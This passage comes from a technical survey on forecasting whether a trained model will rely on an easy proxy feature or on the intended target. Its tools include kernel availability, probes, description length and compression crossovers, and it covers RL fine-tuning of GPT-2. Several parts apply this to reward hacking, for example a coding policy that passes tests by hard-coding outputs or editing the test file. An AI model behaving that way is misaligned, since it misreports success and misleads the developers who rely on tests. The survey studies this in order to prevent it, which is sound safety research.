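The probes above look at a model's activations. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, start instead from how a training step would change the model's outputs. The *neural tangent kernel* (NTK) is a table with a row and a column for every training example. Each entry gives the effect that a small training step on one example has on the output for another. If $f(x)$ is the network's output and $\omega$ its weights, the entry is

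$$K(x, x') = \nabla_\omega f(x) \cdot \nabla_\omega f(x').$$

A large positive entry means that raising the output for one example raises it for the other as well.

Suppose we have four bird photographs, one for each combination of waterbird or landbird with a water or land background. Each photograph is represented by two numbers, $\pm 3$ for the background and $\pm 1$ for the bird. In a linear network, the kernel entry for two photographs is proportional to the dot product of their inputs. Two photographs with the same background and different birds have a dot product of $9 - 1 = 8$, while two with the same bird and different backgrounds have a dot product of $-9 + 1 = -8$. A training step on a waterbird over water therefore raises the output for a landbird over water and lowers it for a waterbird over land.

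An *eigenvector* of the kernel is a pattern of labels across the examples that the model learns at a single rate, and its *eigenvalue* $\lambda$ sets that rate. (An eigenfunction is the same thing for a continuous range of inputs.) After training for time $t$ at learning rate $\eta$, the part of the error that follows the pattern has shrunk to $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$ of its initial size. In the bird example, the eigenvalue is 36 for the background pattern and 4 for the bird pattern. When training has removed 95% of the error that follows the background pattern, it has removed only 28% of the error that follows the bird pattern.

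Lim and colleagues define the availability of a feature, written as a vector $g$ of labels, as

$$A(K, g) = \frac{g^\top K g}{\lVert g \rVert^2 \, \lVert K \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert K \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $K$. The value is high when $g$ lines up with the eigenvectors that have the largest eigenvalues. In the example it is 0.99 for the background and 0.11 for the bird.

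They tested the measure on a pretrained image network, ResNet-18, using 500 training images from each of two standard datasets. In one, 95% of the waterbirds are in front of water. In the other, the task is to recognize blond hair, and most of the blond people are women. In both, the shortcut label (background or gender) had higher availability than the true label. In a separate test with handwritten digits, availability rose as they enlarged a square patch that served as the shortcut.

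These results are weaker evidence for forecasting than they look, because Lim and colleagues identified the photographic shortcuts by inspecting the trained network's predictions. They knew which label those predictions followed before comparing the availabilities. The theory also assumes an extremely wide network whose kernel stays constant during training. Lim and colleagues report that the measure can miss a shortcut when a stronger one dominates the true label.

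Their measure of availability also depends partly on how common a feature is. They prove that, for linear networks, eigenvalues grow with the share of training data in a cluster, so a proxy can score highly just because it is common. A developer who wants to measure only how easy the feature is to learn should compute the kernel on a sample with equal numbers from all four cells.

### Probes that learn the feature themselves

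The kernel measure needs no probe. A high score on the measures that use one may reflect the probe's own learning more than the model's representation. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, test for this with a control task that assigns each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and uses that label wherever the word appears. A probe can succeed at this task only by recognizing words and memorizing their labels. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

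On ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes did about equally well on the real task, but the network's high score on random labels shows that it could have memorized most of the answers. Hewitt and Liang improved selectivity by shrinking the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10. Weight decay and smaller training sets also worked in some settings, but dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably help.

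Measuring description length addresses the same problem with less tuning, because memorizing takes many examples and therefore many bits. On ELMo's lowest layer, Voita and Titov's probe was more accurate on random labels (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the random labels took 302,000 bits to encode and the real ones took 173,000. Across ten probe designs, accuracy was higher on the random labels in eight, while description length was shorter for the real labels in all ten.

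*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks reward pure memorization and look nothing like language, since they give each word one fixed label, so "love" can never be a noun in one sentence and a verb in another. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that other tests had rated the most selective was the least selective on a control task. Selectivity is therefore more reliable for rejecting probes that memorize easily than for making fine comparisons between probes.

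Recent work designs controls around the shortcut that a probe is most likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will help it reach the answer when copied into another run. Earlier states help more often, so a probe could succeed just by detecting position. One control therefore gives all the states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels beat those trained on shuffled labels in all 50 comparisons, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in another. In the coding assistant, a probe could similarly identify the task and predict that a solution is wrong because most solutions to that task in its training data were wrong. Shuffling labels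 within each task, and testing on tasks outside the probe's training data, would expose this shortcut.

A probe can also succeed by reading obvious features of the text. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a model will obey the developer or the user when their instructions conflict. Its best probe reached 97% accuracy, but a classifier given only descriptive data about the prompt reached 80%, so the activations added 17 points. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly compares its probes with a classifier given only sequences of three to five characters from the text.

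If the baseline text classifier can spot hard-coded outputs, the proxy is easy to detect, and the model may well exploit it. But if the classifier seems to detect correctness, the examples probably contain a cue that happens to accompany correct programs, and the target will look easier to extract than it is.

### Correlated features

Holding one rival feature fixed prevents a probe from relying on it, but the probe can still rely on other correlated features. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* describes probes that seemed to detect whether a statement was true but failed on negated statements. It therefore gives more weight to how a probe performs on new kinds of data. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* uses a stricter version of this test, in which probes for reasoning errors must detect a type of error left out of their training data. A developer could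 train a probe for undeserved passes on hard-coded programs, then test it on attempts that pass by editing the test file. If the probe failed, it was probably detecting lookup tables.

Correlated features also make a probe's weights an unreliable guide to where the model stores something. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) warns that probes designed to use few neurons choose arbitrarily among correlated ones, so another run may pick a different set. A forecast should rest on how well probes perform on carefully separated examples, not on which neurons they select.

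### Layers, seeds and sample size

Accuracy and selectivity can rank a model's layers differently. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). The accuracy ranking can also change with the random seed. In Voita and Titov's tests, accuracy was higher on the first layer than on the second with one seed (97.48% against 97.31%) but lower with another (97.38% against 97.48%). Ranking the layers by description length gave the same order with all five seeds they tried. Description length still depends on the order in which the labels arrive, so Kharitonov and Chaabouni averaged it over many seeds.

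Results also depend on how the probe is fitted. The three methods in *How Language Models Choose Sides* peaked at layers 14, 20 and 26 and produced three different directions for the same distinction. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) identifies the wording around the input as another source of variation. A developer can guard against these effects by choosing the method and the rule for selecting a layer in advance, repeating the measurement over several seeds and prompt formats, and reporting the full range of ratios. If the ratios fall on both sides of 1, the measurement doesn't show which feature is easier to extract.

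Too few examples can make a feature look absent when the probe merely lacked the data to find it. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, studied probes for demographic information in text. When every sentence contained an explicit marker, AUROC was about 1. When only some did, it fell to between 0.55 and 0.75. They derive the smallest share of marked examples that a test can reliably detect,

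$$\alpha^*(n) \approx \frac{2.05\,(z_{1-\delta} + z_{1-\gamma})}{s\sqrt{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and $s$ is the distance between the two groups of activations, relative to the spread within each. The $z$ terms depend on the acceptable rates of false alarms ($\delta$) and misses ($\gamma$), and add up to about 2.49 for rates of 5% and 20%. If $s$ is 2, then 100 examples can reveal a feature only when at least a quarter of them carry evidence of it. Detecting a share of 10% takes about 650 examples.

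Sample size matters most when measuring the target, correctness, because many incorrect programs look almost exactly like correct ones. A small sample can make correctness seem impossible to extract, which exaggerates the proxy's advantage.

### Decodable features that the model doesn't use

Even a perfect measure of extractability wouldn't show that a model uses a feature. Lovering and colleagues began with an example from BERT, an early language model from Google. A probe can recover who did what to whom from BERT's representations more than 90% of the time. Yet a BERT model fine-tuned to predict whether one sentence implies another predicted that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", because the two sentences share all their words.

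Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, test whether a model uses a feature by removing it and observing how the model's predictions change. They train a linear probe for the feature, delete the directions it relies on, and repeat until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label. They also delete the same number of random directions to check whether any deletion of that size would hurt the predictions. The table gives their results on word prediction for three features of BERT's last layer.

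| Feature | Probe accuracy | Accuracy of always guessing the most common label | Word prediction before removal | After removing the feature | After removing random directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 86.1% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

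A probe could easily find the starts of phrases, but removing that information did not hurt word prediction. Across six features, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal. Elazar and colleagues also gave the model back the correct value of the removed feature and retrained its output stage. Word prediction mostly recovered, which suggests they had removed little else.

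Removal can also understate how much a model relies on a feature. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) removed information about the correct answer from a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, and the model's accuracy barely changed. The model probably held the same information in several forms, and the removal missed some of them. An unchanged score is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use a feature.

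Amnesic probing tests what the model uses now, whereas the forecast concerns what it will use after more training. A starting policy that doesn't use its knowledge of test files may begin to use it once passing the tests earns reward. Developers should therefore keep a feature on their list even if removing it has no effect. They can repeat the removal test on later checkpoints to see whether the model has started to use the feature.

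*Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) used description length to measure how easily two biases could be extracted from models, one toward word overlap and one toward negation words. It reported that methods meant to stop models from relying on such biases made them easier to extract.

Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz (2022), in *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing*, tested whether probe accuracies can predict how well a language model performs after fine-tuning. They probed 25 models for seven properties, such as verb tense and whether the subject is plural, at each of 12 layers. They used the probe accuracies in a regression to predict each model's score on six language tasks after fine-tuning. With so few models, even meaningless inputs can fit the scores fairly well, so they ran the same regression on random numbers and reported how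 much lower the error was with probe accuracies. The best three probe accuracies reduced the error by 42% to 81%, depending on the task. Some sets of probe accuracies predicted scores less accurately than random numbers did, including the 12 accuracies for plural subjects when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

The size of the improvement is probably overstated, because Zhu and colleagues searched through combinations of 84 probe results to find the best three, and 20 of their 25 models were damaged copies of four others. They also found that the layers most useful for prediction weren't necessarily those where probes were most accurate, so the most decodable layer may not be the right one for a forecast.

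Most importantly, they predicted performance, which can be high whether a model relies on the target or the proxy. Lovering and colleagues instead tested fine-tuned models on cases that separate the two, and found that relative description length correlated with which feature the model used. They caution that they did not establish a causal link.

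## Turning extractability into a forecast in supervised training

A developer can begin to forecast which feature a model will rely on by comparing how easy each feature is to extract and how often each matches the training labels. If the same feature leads on both measures, the developer can predict that the model will rely on it. If the proxy is easier to extract but the target is more predictive, the developer also needs to know how large a gap in predictivity a given advantage in ease can offset.

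Several studies offer forecasts for supervised training, but their usefulness depends on how the researchers obtained their availability figures. Some researchers measured availability before training, as a developer would have to. Others set it themselves when they built the data, which can show that availability matters but not that anyone can measure it. A few inferred it from the trained model's behaviour, which comes too late for a forecast.

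### Equally predictive features

Hermann and Lampinen tested what networks learn when two features predict the label equally well. They generated some pictures in which each shape always had its own colour, and others in which each shape always had its own texture. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on sets of 4,900 pictures, then measured how well a linear decoder could recover each feature from the trained network. Colour was much easier to decode than shape, and shape was easier to decode than texture. Decoders on the untrained networks had produced the same order, so a forecast made from random weights would have been right about both pairs in both architectures.

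This is a small test, since random guessing would get both pairs right a quarter of the time. The two architectures also started with the same ranking, so the second adds little evidence. The test also measured decodability rather than behaviour. After AlexNet was trained on pictures where colour and shape went together, shape was harder to decode from two of its layers than before training, even though it predicted the label perfectly. If a model learns a proxy instead of the target feature, the target may become harder for developers to recover later.

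When two features differ in how well they predict the label, the difference affects how easy each is to decode after training. In another set of pictures, one feature always predicted the label and a second matched the first between 10% and 90% of the time. Training made the first feature easier to decode. The second generally stayed the same or became harder to decode, except when it matched the first 90% of the time, in which case it became slightly easier.

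### Easier but less predictive features

To test whether a network can rely more on an easy feature than on a more predictive one, Hermann and Lampinen trained a five-layer network on strings of 32 bits. The first 16 bits held an easy feature that a single linear layer can extract. The other 16 held a hard feature that depends on how bits combine and that no linear layer can extract. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, while the easy feature's match rate varied from 50% to 100%. They then tested the network on strings where only one of the features was informative. When the easy feature matched the label only 80% of the time, the network already relied on it more than on the hard one. They had designed the features to differ in difficulty, but they also found that the easy feature was more decodable in an untrained network.

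Lovering and colleagues used extractability and a second factor to predict which feature a pretrained language model uses. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), which tests whether reinforcement learning shows the same bias, describes the second factor as the evidence available during fine-tuning, which here means the separating cases that count against the proxy. A developer can measure both factors before fine-tuning starts, and so can forecast which feature the model will use. The two factors also imply that a very extractable proxy should take more separating cases to dislodge than a moderately extractable one.

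Hermann and colleagues measured the trade-off more finely by setting both quantities themselves. Their target matched the label 90% of the time. Their proxy matched it between 50% and 90% of the time, and they amplified it in the input, in some runs by 64 times. Because the two features were correlated, even an ideal classifier would make some use of the proxy. They therefore defined

$$\text{shortcut bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{model}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}},$$

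where reliance is the extent to which a classifier's decisions line up with the proxy more than with the target, over a grid of 900 test points. The bias runs from −1 to 1. One network that they show in detail scored 0.53.

When both features matched the label equally often, networks relied on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied on it even when it was the worse predictor. This bias toward the amplified feature was larger in deeper networks, and larger in networks with a nonlinear activation function than in linear ones. A nonlinear activation function lets a network compute more than weighted sums of its inputs.

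The tangent kernel of a very wide network with one hidden layer gives an explanation. Hermann and colleagues prove that a linear network has no bias toward the more available feature, while a network with the common ReLU activation depends more on feature 1 than on feature 2 when

$$a_1\mu_1 > a_2\mu_2.$$

Here $a_i$ is the amplification of feature $i$, and $\mu_i$ rises with its predictivity. A feature that matches the label 90% of the time has $\mu = 1.28$, one at 85% has 1.04, and one at 60% has 0.25. So a proxy at 85% overtakes a target at 90% once its amplification is 1.24 times the target's, while a proxy at 60% needs about 5.1 times the target's amplification.

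The result for linear networks is consistent with the earlier bird example, where a linear network learned the background much faster than the bird. Rescaling an input doesn't change which linear boundary fits the data best, so amplifying a feature can make a linear network learn it sooner without determining the final boundary.

This exchange rate is crude. The proof approximates the ReLU kernel with a simpler function, and it shows which feature has more influence but not by how much. It also assumes very little variation within each class. Lim and colleagues call that assumption risky for real images, and in their analysis, variation within groups lets a common feature keep extra influence after training has converged. A developer also can't look up the amplification of a feature such as "passes the tests" in a language model.

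Hermann and colleagues also extended their experiments from vectors to images of a circle and a square, whose colours carried the proxy and the target respectively. They varied availability by changing the size of the circle relative to the square. ResNet-18 relied more on the circle as it grew. At a size ratio of four, the network relied more on the circle than on the square even when the circle's colour was the less reliable cue.

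For photographs of birds, the researchers at first had no such way to set availability directly. They kept the bird's appearance 99% predictive of the label and varied how often the background matched it. As the background became more predictive, the network's accuracy on pictures where bird and background disagreed fell much further than an ideal classifier's would have. They concluded that the background was more available than the bird's appearance. This explains the result but couldn't have been used to predict it, because the result is the only evidence for the background's availability.

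In their next, more useful experiment, they made the background less available by enlarging the bird, covering patches of background or removing the background's colour. Accuracy on the conflicting pictures rose each time. Availability therefore seems to cause part of the reliance on the background, and developers can sometimes reduce it without collecting new labels.

### How much data it takes to outweigh the proxy

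None of these results accounts for the size of the training set, which ought to matter. The network that preferred an 80% cue to a 90% one had only 256 examples, so it saw few cases in which the 90% cue was right and the 80% cue was wrong. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) derives an exchange rate that depends on the amount of data.

They treat training as a search for the shortest way to transmit the labels. A sender first transmits a model $p$, which takes $L(p)$ bits, and then uses it to encode the $N$ labels. The expected total is

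$$L(p) + N\,(H + D(p)).$$

$H$ is the average number of bits per label that even a perfect model would need, because some labels are random. $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits that $p$ needs beyond that. Since $NH$ is the same for every model, the comparison comes down to

$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p),$$

the model cost plus $N$ times the excess data cost. An easy feature has a low $L$, and a predictive one has a low $D$. Setting the totals for the target and the proxy equal gives the number of examples at which they tie:

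$$N^* = \frac{L_{\text{target}} - L_{\text{proxy}}}{D_{\text{proxy}} - D_{\text{target}}}.$$

As an invented example, suppose a model that uses the target requires 5,000 bits plus an excess of 0.02 bits per example, while one that uses the proxy requires 1,000 bits plus an excess of 0.10 bits per example. The totals are equal at $4{,}000 / 0.08 = 50{,}000$ examples, and beyond that the model that uses the target has the smaller total.

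| Training examples | Total for the proxy (bits) | Total for the target (bits) | Predicted winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 5,200 | Proxy |
| 50,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 | Tie |
| 200,000 | 21,000 | 9,000 | Target |

We can convert excess costs back into predictivity. If the input fully determines the label, a feature that matches the label 98.7% of the time has an excess cost of about 0.10 bits, and one that matches it 99.8% of the time has an excess cost of about 0.02 bits. Suppose the developers double the share of training cases in which the proxy gives the wrong answer, from 1.3% to about 2.7%, while the target's predictivity stays the same. The proxy's excess cost rises to 0.18 bits, and the crossover falls to 25,000 examples. At either crossover, the training set contains roughly 650 to 700 cases that contradict the proxy, so for these excess costs, the number of such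 cases matters much more than the size of the dataset.

To estimate the model's description length, Marty and colleagues use the prequential code described earlier, but count only the bits above the network's final rate. A simple model, in this sense, is one that a network learns from few examples. The estimate works only if the learning curve is long enough for the rate to settle. In the earlier invented example with 400 labels, the proxy took 150 bits and ended at 0.1 bits per label, which leaves $150 - 40 = 110$ bits for the model. The target took 330 bits and ended at 0.7 bits per label, which leaves $330 - 280 = 50$. The target appears simpler, but only because its probe had barely begun to learn.

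They tested the prediction by training networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was below 5. The digit's shape always gave the right answer, and its colour matched the label 75% of the time. To measure how hard each feature was to extract, they trained separate networks on data in which they had shuffled all the other features. They then calculated the dataset size at which networks should start to rely more on shape than on colour. To check this, they trained new networks on the original data at many sizes and looked for the size at which shuffling the shapes began to hurt accuracy more than shuffling the colours.

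Across all the versions tested, the predicted and observed crossovers had a correlation of 0.976 and were close to equal. As the formula implies, networks stopped relying on the colour cue at smaller dataset sizes when the cue was noisier. This is strong evidence by the standards of the field, because the model costs came from networks that never trained on data in which the features competed.

The method takes too much compute to use on a large model, though, because each point on the learning curve requires training a network from scratch until it converges. For this reason, Marty and colleagues kept to small networks with two hidden layers. The method also requires features that researchers can shuffle independently. They could recolour a digit without changing its shape, but researchers can't change whether a program is correct without changing other features of the program.

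The formula also predicts a sudden switch between features, but the networks shifted gradually and used both near the crossover. A forecast of a single feature is therefore least reliable when the two totals are close.

### When more data favours the proxy

More data of the same kind helps only if the target is the better predictor. Marty and colleagues built a second version of the digit task in which the target, shape, was the worse predictor. They flipped 15% of the labels at random, so shape could predict at most 85% of them. They also divided the images into two equally common groups with opposite colour codes, which made colour useless to a network that couldn't tell the groups apart. A strip of pixels at the edge of each image identified its group, but a network had to memorize 100 arbitrary patterns to use it. A network that had done so could combine group and colour to predict every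 label, including the flipped ones.

At intermediate dataset sizes, the trained networks relied mainly on shape. With more data they switched to the patterns, as predicted, and would have failed on images from a new group. Adding patterns raises the model cost, which should delay the switch. The paper reports this delay in its text, but one of its captions describes the switch as coming earlier.

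A similar calculation applies to a reward model trained to predict test results. In the earlier set of 10,000 programs, passing the tests matched the reward every time and correctness matched it 99.3% of the time, so predicting the reward from correctness takes about 0.06 extra bits per program. Suppose that learning to recognize correct programs takes 1,000 bits and learning the quirks of the tests takes 5,000. The forecast is the feature with the smaller total, so it is correctness up to $4{,}000 / 0.06$, or about 67,000 programs, and passing the tests beyond that. If the quirks take fewer bits to learn than correctness does, the forecast is passing the tests at every size.

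Marty and colleagues suggest that limiting training data can protect the intended feature. This protection would be fragile, because the safe amount of data depends on quantities that are hard to estimate. Correcting the rewards in cases where the proxy and the intended feature diverge is safer, because more data then helps.

### Photographs and pretrained networks

Pretraining should also change the forecast. Marty and colleagues argue that complex features take fewer bits to encode after pretraining because the weights already contain some of their structure. If pretraining reduced the target feature in the invented example from 5,000 bits to 1,800, the crossover would fall from 50,000 examples to 10,000.

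Lim and colleagues saw such a reversal with photographs of dogs and cats. In their training set, 95% of the cats and 5% of the dogs were dark. When a ResNet-18 started from random weights, the colour-based label scored higher than the true label on the kernel measure of availability early and late in training, and the finished network relied on the colour-based label. When the ResNet-18 was pretrained on ImageNet, a large photo collection that includes dogs and cats, the true label scored higher throughout, and the finished network relied more on it. The images and labels were the same in both cases, so only the starting weights can explain the difference, which supports the earlier advice to measure the checkpoint that training will start from.

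Their results on the two standard datasets described earlier are less convincing. For the bird photographs, the shortcut label was "waterbird only if the background is water", which differs from the true label only for waterbirds over land. On test images of those birds, the network's answers matched the shortcut label 53% of the time and the true label 47%. Across the whole test set, they matched the shortcut label about 83% of the time and the true label about 82%. For hair colour, the figures were 95.3% and 95.1%.

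The differences in availability were small too. Lim and colleagues reported them at the 1,000th training step, not before training, and averaged them over five runs. For the bird photographs, the shortcut was more available by 0.015 ± 0.045 with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, and by 0.018 ± 0.008 with squared error. For hair colour, the differences were 0.020 ± 0.016 with cross-entropy and 0.026 ± 0.009 with squared error. A developer who measured a single run on the bird photographs with cross-entropy could easily have got the opposite ranking.

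The ranking was wrong in one variant, where Lim and colleagues shrank the birds by 40% and trained a network from random weights. The label "water in the background" had lower availability than the true label throughout training, yet the finished network's answers were closer to the background label. They traced the error to a candidate they had not listed, which was answering "landbird" every time. The network learned this constant answer first because most of the training images showed landbirds. The true label agrees with the constant answer more often than the background label does, which inflated the true label's availability.

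### When training never finds the better feature

A compression account assumes that training finds the shortest description of the data. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) shows that a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, can fail to find it. The experiments use features called parities. The input is a string of bits, and the label depends on whether a hidden subset, about half of the bits, contains an odd or even number of ones. A longer string makes the subset harder to find, so Paren uses length to set availability and noise to set predictivity. The experiments compare a small transformer with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain network of fully connected layers.

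With a single noiseless feature and 10,000 training steps, the MLP behaved as expected, reliably learning strings of up to 16 bits from 8,000 examples and up to 22 bits from 80,000. The transformer also learned strings of up to 16 bits from 8,000 examples, but it did worse with more. When every batch contained new examples, it failed on strings longer than 10 bits. The table shows its results for 18 bits, where guessing scores 50%.

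| Training examples | Training accuracy, 10,000 steps | Test accuracy, 10,000 steps | Training accuracy, steps in proportion to data | Test accuracy, steps in proportion to data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% | 81.7% | 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% | 86.7% | 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% | 54.9% | 79.2% | 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% | 100% | 100% |

With 2,400 examples and 10,000 steps, the transformer memorized the training set. With 80,000 examples, it couldn't fit the training set in the steps allowed. Giving it ten times as many steps solved the problem at that size. Both 8,000-example results come from 10,000 steps, so the five-point difference in their test accuracy gives an idea of the noise. More data slowed the transformer down even when Paren increased the steps in proportion. At 22 bits, its training accuracy was 90.4% with 24,000 examples and only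 77.1% with 240,000.

The crossover formula would therefore mislead a developer who added data without adding training steps, because the target might become the shorter description while the transformer moved further from learning it.

When Paren put two features in competition, the results fitted the formula better. One feature was 8 bits long and matched the label 85% of the time. He varied the other's length from 6 to 12 bits and its match rate from 50% to 100%. With at least 80,000 examples, both architectures learned to use the more predictive feature in every case, even when it was the longer one. The transformer was again trained for a number of steps proportional to the amount of data. Enough data and training can apparently overcome a preference for the easier feature, at least when the model can learn the harder one.

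A harder test had five weak features, each matching the label 60% of the time, and one strong feature that always matched it. The weak features had two, four or six bits each. A majority vote among them would be right about 68% of the time if their errors were independent, so the strong feature was far more predictive. With 8,000 examples, both architectures fitted the training set almost perfectly but struggled to use the strong feature once it reached 10 bits, or 14 bits when the weak features had only two. A forecast that ranked only the strong and weak features would have left out the possibility that the models would memorize the examples.

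Training on an endless supply of new examples rules out memorization. The MLP improved in every case, but the transformer often did worse, and it failed to learn the strong feature when the string was long. Under the compression account, unlimited data should have guaranteed that the model would rely on the strong feature over a competing one.

The transformer also handled a feature that often gave the wrong answer better than the MLP, which tended to memorize the noisy labels, but the MLP handled long strings better. The same pair of features could therefore require different forecasts for the two networks, even with identical data. The comparison is confounded, because the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters and the two networks used different learning rates and regularization. Paren chose the bit lengths himself and didn't probe either network beforehand, so his experiments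 don't show whether a measurement would have predicted the difference.

He suspects that varied data weakens the signal in each training step that points the transformer to the right bits, but he hasn't tested this. Starting with fewer examples did help. With 80,000 examples, he restricted the transformer to a tenth of them for the first 10%, 50% or 90% of training before giving it the rest, and 90% worked best. The order in which a transformer sees its data can therefore affect whether it learns a hard feature within a given number of steps, and none of the availability measures above accounts for that order.

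## Testing the forecast on reinforcement learning agents and language policies

The forecasts so far concern models that learn from labels, but an assistant's final training usually relies on reward, which carries less information. If a policy always responds to a cue the same way, it can't learn from training that a different response would have received more reward. So the rule for supervised learning, that a model uses the more extractable feature unless enough training cases count against it, may not hold under reinforcement learning.

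### Predicting which cue GPT-2 will follow

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* is the first direct test. The researchers adapted Lovering and colleagues' supervised design to the small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They prompted it with the openings of film reviews and rewarded it for continuing with positive text if the prompt contained a target feature, and with negative text otherwise. A sentiment classifier scored each prompt together with its continuation. The researchers trained the model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older relative of GRPO. In PPO, a second network, the critic, estimates the expected reward, and training reinforces attempts that beat the estimate.

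Each prompt started with a short prefix that determined which of the two features were present. In one task, the target was the word "film" instead of "movie", and the proxy was the word "A" at the start. "A film review:" had both features, "Movie review:" had neither, and "A movie review:" had only the proxy. A model that followed the proxy would write positive text after "A movie review:" and lose reward.

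A share $p$ of the training prompts were "proxy only", and the rest were split equally between "both" and "neither". The proxy therefore gave the wrong answer on a share $p$ of them. The researchers kept "target only" prompts for testing.

Before the reinforcement learning, they measured each feature's description length in the starting policy, averaging over five random seeds. To measure the target, they trained probes to tell "both" prompts from "proxy only" prompts, which required no "target only" examples. They compared the two features using the same ratio as earlier, which is below 1 when the proxy is easier to extract.

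The model was first trained with $p = 0$, so both features fitted the reward perfectly. Across six pairs of features, with ratios from 0.19 to 5.64, the model earned more reward on separating prompts when the target was relatively easier to extract. At the highest ratio, 5.64, it followed the target even on "target only" prompts, although no training prompt had separated the two features. The same correlation appeared in a second set of four tasks about toxic text.

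The researchers measured description length before training, so this tests a forecast rather than only explaining a result. The test is lenient, though. In the two most extreme pairs, they had deliberately made one feature almost impossible to extract, so it was easy to guess which feature the model would use. They also didn't fit a rule on some pairs and use it to predict the others.

### How much contrary evidence the model needed

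The researchers then raised $p$ to see how many "proxy only" prompts the model needed before it earned high reward on new prompts of that kind. When the target was the easier feature, the model did well whatever the share of these prompts. The table shows the three tasks where the proxy was easier.

| Target feature | Proxy feature | Bits for the target | Bits for the proxy | Ratio | Share of "proxy only" prompts needed |
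| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The word "film" instead of "movie" | "A" at the start | 174 | 113 | 0.65 | 1% |
| A high rating out of 10 | The word "review" after the rating | 207 | 117 | 0.57 | 5% |
| An even number of spaces near the start | A dash at the start | 907 | 171 | 0.19 | 50% |

These shares come to about 250, 1,200 and 12,300 of the 24,576 training prompts. The supervised rule predicts this order, since a harder target requires more evidence against the proxy.

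The 50% figure, though, probably reflects a model that stopped following the proxy without ever learning the target. When half the training prompts are "proxy only", a quarter are "both" and a quarter are "neither", so the target is absent from three quarters of them. A model that always writes negative text is right on all of those, and on every "proxy only" test prompt. Reward on the "both" prompts dropped sharply in this task, and the researchers suggest that the model had learned to write negative text regardless of the prompt.

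Only two tasks remain to show how much evidence a given ratio requires. Their ratios, 0.65 ± 0.05 and 0.57 ± 0.05, differ by little more than the variation between probing runs, yet one task needed five times as many contrary prompts as the other. A developer could use these results to predict that a hard target will need more evidence, but not how much more.

The amounts also look large compared with what the crossover formula for supervised training predicts. In the earlier invented example, 650 to 700 contrary cases outweighed a difference of 4,000 bits, or about six bits per case. At that rate, 15 cases would offset the 90-bit difference in the rating task, but 1% of the prompts, or about 250 cases, was not enough. The comparison is rough, because the formula assumes that training finds the shortest description and the two measures count bits differently, but it fits the idea that a model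 learns less from a reward on a sampled continuation than from a label.

A smaller experiment with invented data gives cleaner support for the trade-off. The researchers trained a four-layer transformer to read ten digits and write five more, in ascending order if the target feature was present and descending order otherwise. The proxy was always the presence of a 2 in the prompt. When the target was the presence of a 1, which was equally easy to extract, the model earned over 90% of the maximum reward with 10% "proxy only" prompts. When the target was a match between the first and last digits, the extractability ratio was 0.29. The model then did poorly on separating prompts at the same 10% share and needed much more contrary evidence.

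### Limits of the GPT-2 result

The "target only" prompts test whether a model follows the target when the proxy is absent. A model that ignores the proxy may still fail this test. More contrary evidence clearly helped in the rating task, possibly because both of its features were particular words in particular places, but it didn't in most of the other tasks. The model may have learned a separate response to each of the three kinds of training prompt, which gave it no rule for the fourth. A forecast that predicts only whether the model will follow the target or the proxy leaves out this possibility.

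The researchers also discarded runs in which the model failed to earn high reward on "neither" prompts, and did not report how many. They argue that developers wouldn't use such a model. That is reasonable, but it means the result forecasts what a model learns if training goes well. They planted only one pair of features in each task, while a real assistant has many rival cues at once.

The experiment tests extractability only when the starting policy already produces both positive and negative text. The original GPT-2 leaned toward positive text, so the researchers started from a version without that bias, which let training sample and reward both kinds of continuation from the beginning. The results therefore don't show whether an easily read cue will lead to an exploit that the policy almost never tries. Forecasts based on how often the policy produces an exploit address that problem.

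### A related test on a larger model

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on a modern, larger language model. The same researchers trained the large version of GPT-2 and saw a similar pattern, but they lacked the hardware to measure the large model's description lengths, so they used the small model's instead.

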